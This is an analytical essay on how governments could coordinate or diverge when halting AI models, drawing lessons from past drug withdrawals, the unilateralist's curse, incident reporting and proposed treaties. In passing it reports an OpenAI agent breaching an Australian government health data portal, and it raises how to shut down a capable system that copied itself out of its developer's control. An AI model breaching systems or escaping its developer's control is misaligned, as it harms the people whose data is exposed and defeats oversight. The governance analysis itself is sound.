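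### The comparison with medicines

Like the AI Act, EU medicines law lets one state act first and leaves the final decision to the Commission. But when a state suspends a medicine, expert committees review the evidence whether or not anyone objects. Under Article 81 of the AI Act, the Commission reviews a national measure only if it or another state objects. Otherwise the measure extends to the whole Union. Under that rule, France's 2011 halt of pioglitazone would have extended across the Union unless the Commission or another state had objected within three months. The AI Act also doesn't require a scientific committee to give a public opinion on the national measure and record its members' dissent, as the EMA's drug safety committee must. A medicines regulator judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, while an authority using Article 79 mainly checks whether an AI system breaks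 the rules. A separate article covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

### What exists between jurisdictions

Outside the EU, governments have channels for discussing AI incidents but no general duty to tell one another about a halt or to share the evidence behind it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, comes closest to creating such a duty. Its parties are to exchange relevant information "as appropriate", so each government decides what to share and when.

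In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The United States calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help if an incident in one country threatened the other. But each government would choose what to share, and either may consider the details of a model's hacking abilities too sensitive to give to its main rival.

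The network of AI safety institutes is closer to the contacts between drug regulators. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, founded it with the EU in November 2024. China was not a founder. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and have tested models together, which should make their results easier to compare. But the network cannot halt a model, and most of its member institutes are research bodies with no power to halt one in their own countries.

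Governments also lack a common way to describe the evidence. After the Fable 5 halt, Anthropic pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Two governments using the scale could at least tell whether they disagreed about the facts. They would still have to decide what score justified a halt, and the companies drafting the scale have an interest in a high threshold.

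For now, most of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most capable models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, but the promise does not cover other governments. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, in which case a duty to report does little to help.

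## What the drug cases imply for uncoordinated AI halts

Even if governments had the same evidence about a dangerous AI system, they probably wouldn't all halt it. France and the EMA's human medicines committee held nearly the same view of pioglitazone's cancer risk but made opposite decisions. Five medicines can't show how governments will treat AI, but the reasons for disagreement look at least as strong for AI as for medicines.

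Governments could disagree about whether to halt the same AI model, partly because their countries differ in how much they benefit from it and how exposed they are to its risks. A country whose hospitals and companies depend on the model would lose more from a halt than one where few people use it. If the model is good at hacking, a country with old and poorly defended computer networks has more to fear from it. Governments will presumably also continue to want different amounts of proof before they act.

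Differences in legal powers explained little of why drug regulators reached different decisions, because each regulator could usually have achieved roughly the same result as the other. These differences will probably matter more for AI. In June 2026 the US government could cause Claude Fable 5 to go offline worldwide, whereas under the AI Act an EU member state worried about such a model can do little more than ask the Commission to act.

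A government with access to an AI model can rerun a test that alarmed another government, whereas drug regulators can't repeat a patient's liver failure. This should settle more disputes about facts, but it won't settle how much risk to accept, the question that divided the FDA's advisers over rosiglitazone.

### Where the comparison fails

When troglitazone left the British market in 1997, British patients were safe from it regardless of what the FDA did. Of the five medicines, only the AstraZeneca vaccine was a partial exception, because unvaccinated people can infect others across a border.

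An AI halt gives the same protection against local harm, meaning harm from using a system within the country. Italy's 2023 order stopped ChatGPT from collecting more data from users in Italy, even though no other country joined in.

A national halt is much less effective against cross-border harm, such as a cyberattack launched from abroad. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. An Australian ban on OpenAI's products would not have stopped an agent running on servers in another country.

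Cross-border harm also changes a government's incentives. A drug regulator weighs benefits and harms to much the same patients. Suppose an AI model brings the world a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a harm of 4 if it is not. By the threshold rule, the world should halt it when the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. But if the developer's home country gets half of the benefit and only a tenth of the harm, its own threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.56. At a probability of 0.4, the home country gains from keeping the model while the world as a whole loses. This conflict comes from different stakes, not different readings of the evidence, so sharing more evidence would not help.

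The home country's decision matters most when a company serves its model from abroad. Other governments can block access for their own residents, which deals with most local harm, but they can't switch the model off. Few countries could switch off such a model, since the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

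When a model's weights are public, as DeepSeek's are, blocking the official app still protects most ordinary users from local harm. It hardly hinders a determined attacker, though, so governments can only prepare for misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, suggests that bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could help countries assess threats in the same way and agree on safeguards.

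Governments could also halt the development of new models but allow the use of existing ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines an agreement under which companies would have to stop research that advances the most capable AI, but could continue to serve the models they already had. This would address cross-border dangers from future models but would not reduce today's local harms.

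### Two calculations for ten states

Suppose ten states independently decide whether to halt a product that is safe enough to keep, and a halt by any one of them stops it everywhere. If each state has a 5% chance of halting it wrongly, the chance that none does is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of a needless global stop is about 40%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. If each of N agents can act alone and has a probability p of wrongly thinking that it should, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even if no agent is selfish or biased. The most mistaken agent decides for everyone, and its error is likely to be larger when there are more agents.

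Bostrom and colleagues argue that when any one of several agents could act alone, each should demand stronger evidence before doing so. In their example, where the typical error in an agent's estimate of the benefit is 1, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when two agents could act, or 1 when four could. By the same reasoning, a government whose order would shut down a model everywhere should demand stronger evidence than one whose order affects only its own residents.

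Drug regulators seldom face this curse because their halts apply only within their own borders. The order against Fable 5 reached beyond the issuing country, but only a government with power over the developer or its servers could have issued it. If just two states had such power over a model, the chance of a needless stop would be about 10%.

Now suppose that the product is dangerous, that the harm crosses borders, and that a halt works only if all ten states join. Each state rightly halts with probability 0.8, so the chance that all ten do is 0.8^10, or about 11%. For a 90% chance of success, each state would have to be about 99% likely to halt. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, because any one agent can block the plan, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it. If only two states had to join, the chance of success would be 64%. That figure may fit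 the most advanced models better, given how much computing capacity the United States and China hold.

States could also agree in advance on how many of them must halt a product before all of them do.

| States that must halt before the product stops everywhere | Chance of stopping a safe product | Chance of stopping a dangerous product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 1% | Nearly 100% |
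| 6 of 10 | Under 0.001% | 97% |
| 10 of 10 | Practically zero | 11% |
| Any number, if all ten always decide alike | 5% | 80% |

The first four rows assume that the states' errors are independent, in which case a rule requiring three or six states works extremely well. But if all ten rely on the same flawed test report, they may all be wrong together. If their errors always coincided, ten states would be no better than one under any rule. If they decided alike half the time and independently the other half, the chance of a needless stop under the one-state rule would be about 23%, and a halt that needed all ten would succeed about 45% of the time. But good shared evidence should also make each state less likely to err.

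Regulators can also make the same error because they copy each other. According to the press digest Medical Brief, Nicola Magrini, the director of Italy's medicines agency, said that Italy had paused the AstraZeneca vaccine because other European countries had. At the time, the agency's president was saying that there was no danger. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains how copying can be rational for each decider and still bad for the group. Once the first two have made the same choice, a third who sees only their choices may do best to ignore its own evidence and follow them. Everyone after it may do best to follow too, and then the later deciders' evidence never influences the outcome.

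If eight of the ten states copied the first two, the chance that all ten would halt a dangerous product would rise from 11% to 64%. The chance that all ten would wrongly keep it would be 4%. But copying is not necessarily a mistake. In an experiment where everyone could see all the evidence, *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) found some benefit in also letting people see one another's choices.

### The case for separate decisions

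In the drug cases, any single decision would have suited some countries badly. In 2021 a pause did more harm in Italy, where infections were rising, than in Denmark, which had its epidemic under control. Ixchiq could benefit residents of La Réunion more than American tourists. Local harms from AI will probably also vary by country, depending on which languages a system handles well, who uses it and what alternatives they have. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, has said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

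Separate decisions also limit the damage when a regulator is wrong or too close to a company. The FDA took a critical reviewer off troglitazone after its maker complained, but that did not bind the British regulator, which later refused to let the drug back. To sway a joint decision, a company or politician needs to win over only one body. Bostrom and colleagues take seriously a related objection to their principle, that people who defied their peers brought about much of what we now regard as progress, and that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, if he had followed it. They reply that people may remember the defiance that turned out well and forget the rest.

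A country that keeps a product can also produce evidence for those that halted it, as Brazil's campaign with Ixchiq is doing now. But its patients may be harmed in the process. Much of what Britain learned about troglitazone after 1997 came from Americans whose livers had failed. The evidence is also only useful if someone collects it properly. With troglitazone, the FDA relied on liver tests for more than a year without knowing how many patients had them.

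This is a good argument for local AI harms. If one country halted a chatbot for teenagers and its neighbour did not, researchers could compare the two. The comparison does not work for cross-border harms, because the country that continues also endangers the one that stopped.

### The case for coordination

Conflicting decisions may reduce public trust, although the evidence from 2021 is mixed. *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) used daily surveys in eight Western countries and found that acceptance fell in several of them, partly in response to pauses in other countries. But the pauses had no effect on vaccination intentions in Britain, according to the University of Stirling's *AstraZeneca suspension did not impact vaccine intentions*. One expert even thought that pausing might help keep a cautious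 public's trust, in a comment published by the Science Media Centre. The possible loss of trust is therefore a reason for governments to explain their disagreements, but hardly a sufficient reason to decide together.

Relocation is a bigger problem for AI halts than for drug withdrawals, because patients can't easily follow a drug abroad but a developer can move its work. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a data centre for the most advanced AI took about four months. A company would therefore need some time to build new facilities, but much less to rent existing computers. If the first country blocks the service, moving the servers doesn't bring back local harm, but cross-border harm can remain as great as before.

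Competition may be the hardest problem, and the drug cases offer little guidance on it. Britain did not fall behind the United States by giving up troglitazone. OpenAI, by contrast, has cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement saying that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to help build the means to slow down together. The signatories did not all agree on how to do this or whether it would work. One from Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan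 to a panicked response in a crisis.

States have the same worry as companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that they may refuse limits unless they can check that others are keeping to them, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, calls American limits symbolic at best if China and Europe follow different rules. That is too strong, because a country with three quarters of the world's computing capacity can reduce cross-border danger a good deal by itself, at least for a while.

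How long a leader can pause without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The 18-day halt of Fable 5 lasted less than a tenth of that, and Anthropic could keep developing other models during it. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a leader who pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because followers advance partly by learning from the leader and have less to learn as they catch up. Competitive pressure is therefore a good reason to coordinate long halts on development but a poor reason to refuse a short one. It also has little bearing on whether Italy should block a chatbot.

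Countries can mostly decide for themselves about local harm, as they do with medicines, but to prevent cross-border harm they need the cooperation of at least the states where developers and servers are. Even then, their rules don't have to be the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point and recommends that governments look instead for gaps between their rules that an AI system could pass through.

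### Incident data and notice before a halt

Shared incident data would have helped with Ixchiq. The FDA and the EMA worked from overlapping lists of cases, and the European files contained a positive test in a 64-year-old that the head of the FDA's biologics centre apparently didn't know about.

AI incident reporting is much patchier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 27 provisions in force for reporting serious incidents, with different kinds of deadline. Some rely on rules from other fields, such as privacy or finance. Under those rules, even a severe incident may not have to be reported if it exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment.

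*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes common categories of incident and reporting deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies notify a government agency within 24 hours, as American laboratories must when an organism escapes, and that the agency coordinate the response. Neither proposal would by itself share the reports with other governments. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for systems to share reports of serious incidents, but the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)).

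Some people want companies to report every incident and near miss, while the AI Act requires them to report only serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that wider duties would burden both companies and the authorities that have to read the reports. Reporting serious incidents is probably enough for local harm, because regulators can act after the first cases. Near misses matter more when harm could cross borders, since the first real case could be a disaster. Companies may hide near misses if they expect punishment, so an Indian proposal for a national database that carries no threat of penalty seems sensible.

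Common data will take a long time to build. Drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States have detailed joint guidelines on reporting side effects, yet their requirements still differ, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*.

Giving notice before a halt is a more modest step, and the FDA and the EMA already do this for each other. Their contact over rosiglitazone let them announce their decisions together, with their reasons, even though the decisions differed. For AI, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends that the parties commit in advance to notifying one another, use compatible procedures and have a standing place to meet. It models these recommendations on international health and nuclear agreements.

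The planned channel between the United States and China would serve part of this purpose. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said it should let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. The channel is for incidents, and neither government has publicly promised to give notice of halts.

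Advance notice of a halt also carries a risk that drug regulators don't face. A rival that learns of a weakness in a model may exploit it, and a company that learns of a coming halt could publish the model's weights. A few days' notice would add little risk when the harms are local, but when a model has a dangerous hacking ability, governments would do better to tell one another only when they act.

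### Deadlines for review and published reasons

A fixed date for joint review worked fairly well in 2021. The EMA gave its preliminary findings a week after Denmark's pause, and most countries were soon using the vaccine again. Under the AI Act, a dispute between member states can last six months from notification of the national measure, which is a long time for a product that companies replace several times a year. A first review within a few weeks would be more useful, with a second one later if the evidence was still unclear.

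Scientists have limited their own research before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

A halt on AI development would need a longer period. Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke also warns that under a fixed term, developers who expect the halt to lapse can spend the time preparing to race ahead, and everyone who wants it to end will lobby around the same date.

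Gan gives a different reason not to leave such a halt unattended. Computers become more powerful during a pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, which leaves the others less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides until month 18.9. The exact figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but it seems right that cooperation becomes harder to sustain as a pause goes on.

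Publishing the reasons for a halt would help whether or not governments agreed. The French agency called pioglitazone's cancer risk slight but never explained publicly why that risk outweighed the benefits. The FDA's memorandum on Ixchiq was better because outsiders could check its arithmetic and see that it gave no source for its rate of 485 serious events per 100,000. The American order against Fable 5 gave no specific reasons.

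A common format could ask each government for five things:

- the evidence it used and how sure it was of the harm
- who would suffer the harm, and whether they were inside the country
- what people would lose through the halt
- why a restriction would not be enough
- what would end the halt

The third item would have exposed the real disagreement over pioglitazone. The last would give a company something to work towards, as the EMA did when it told GSK what would lift the suspension of rosiglitazone.

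Governments and companies have taken a small step in this direction. The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that seven companies joined in November 2026, commits its signatories to publishing non-sensitive test results in standard formats in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Developers also promised to establish ways of interrupting their models. But Libnanews noted that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, and publishing test results is not the same as publishing the reasons for a halt. Details of a hacking method would also have to stay confidential, so other governments might need a fuller explanation than the public gets.

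Keeping even a simple public record takes some discipline. Zeitoun and colleagues could trace safety letters from four national regulators, but could not establish which letters the EMA itself had issued.

### Automatic halts and licences

The most ambitious arrangement is a temporary halt that starts automatically everywhere. If one country's decision could trigger it, Denmark's pause in March 2021 would have stopped the AstraZeneca vaccine across the EU. At January 2021 infection rates, delaying vaccination by a week would have led to about 20 more COVID-19 deaths per million average recipients, compared with 0.7 reported clot deaths per million. Requiring several countries to act first would reduce false alarms, but by less than the ten-state table suggests, because several countries that paused in 2021 were following one another.

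Most proposals for AI use a test result as the trigger instead. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises by developers to delay any model that can do a certain dangerous thing until certain safeguards are in place. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor and understand AI behaviour better. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

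Agreeing on a trigger beforehand helps because nobody yet knows whose product it will stop, but people may then argue about the measurement instead. Under the FDA's limits for heart risk in diabetes drugs, rosiglitazone would have passed or failed depending on which study the agency used. A trigger based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, may have a similar problem. A model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous, and a narrower model that predicts it less well could still be good at hacking.

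Promises between companies also leave open what happens if one company breaks its promise. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes joint government procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting models, based on the World Health Organization's emergency committee. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would restrict research and enforce the limits through diplomacy and sanctions, then through stronger measures if those failed. It would start with transparency and reach the full restrictions in stages.

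A treaty of this kind needs some physical means of stopping AI work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers control of advanced chips the main one, whether by limiting who can have them, monitoring their use or shutting them off. Chip controls would help little against a model that needs few chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how the world would shut down a capable system that had copied itself out of its developer's control.

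None of these mechanisms seems worthwhile for local harm, because each country can already protect its own people. A short automatic halt could be worthwhile for cross-border harm if the United States and China took part, but that looks unlikely at present. Donald Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, and Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the incident channel and the dialogue may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

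Governments could instead require a licence before release, as they do for medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for this approach in the United States, but recommends completing several preparatory steps before a regulator applies it to the most advanced models. A licence puts the burden of proof on the company, as Glaxo found when it tried to bring troglitazone back to Britain. Licensing also lets a regulator stop a model before anyone can copy its weights.

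But licences from separate countries would not solve the problem of published weights. If ten states could each permit publication, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly permitting a dangerous model, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40%. Once published, the model would be available in the other nine states too. Bostrom and colleagues saw the same problem in leaving such decisions to national laws, since the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.
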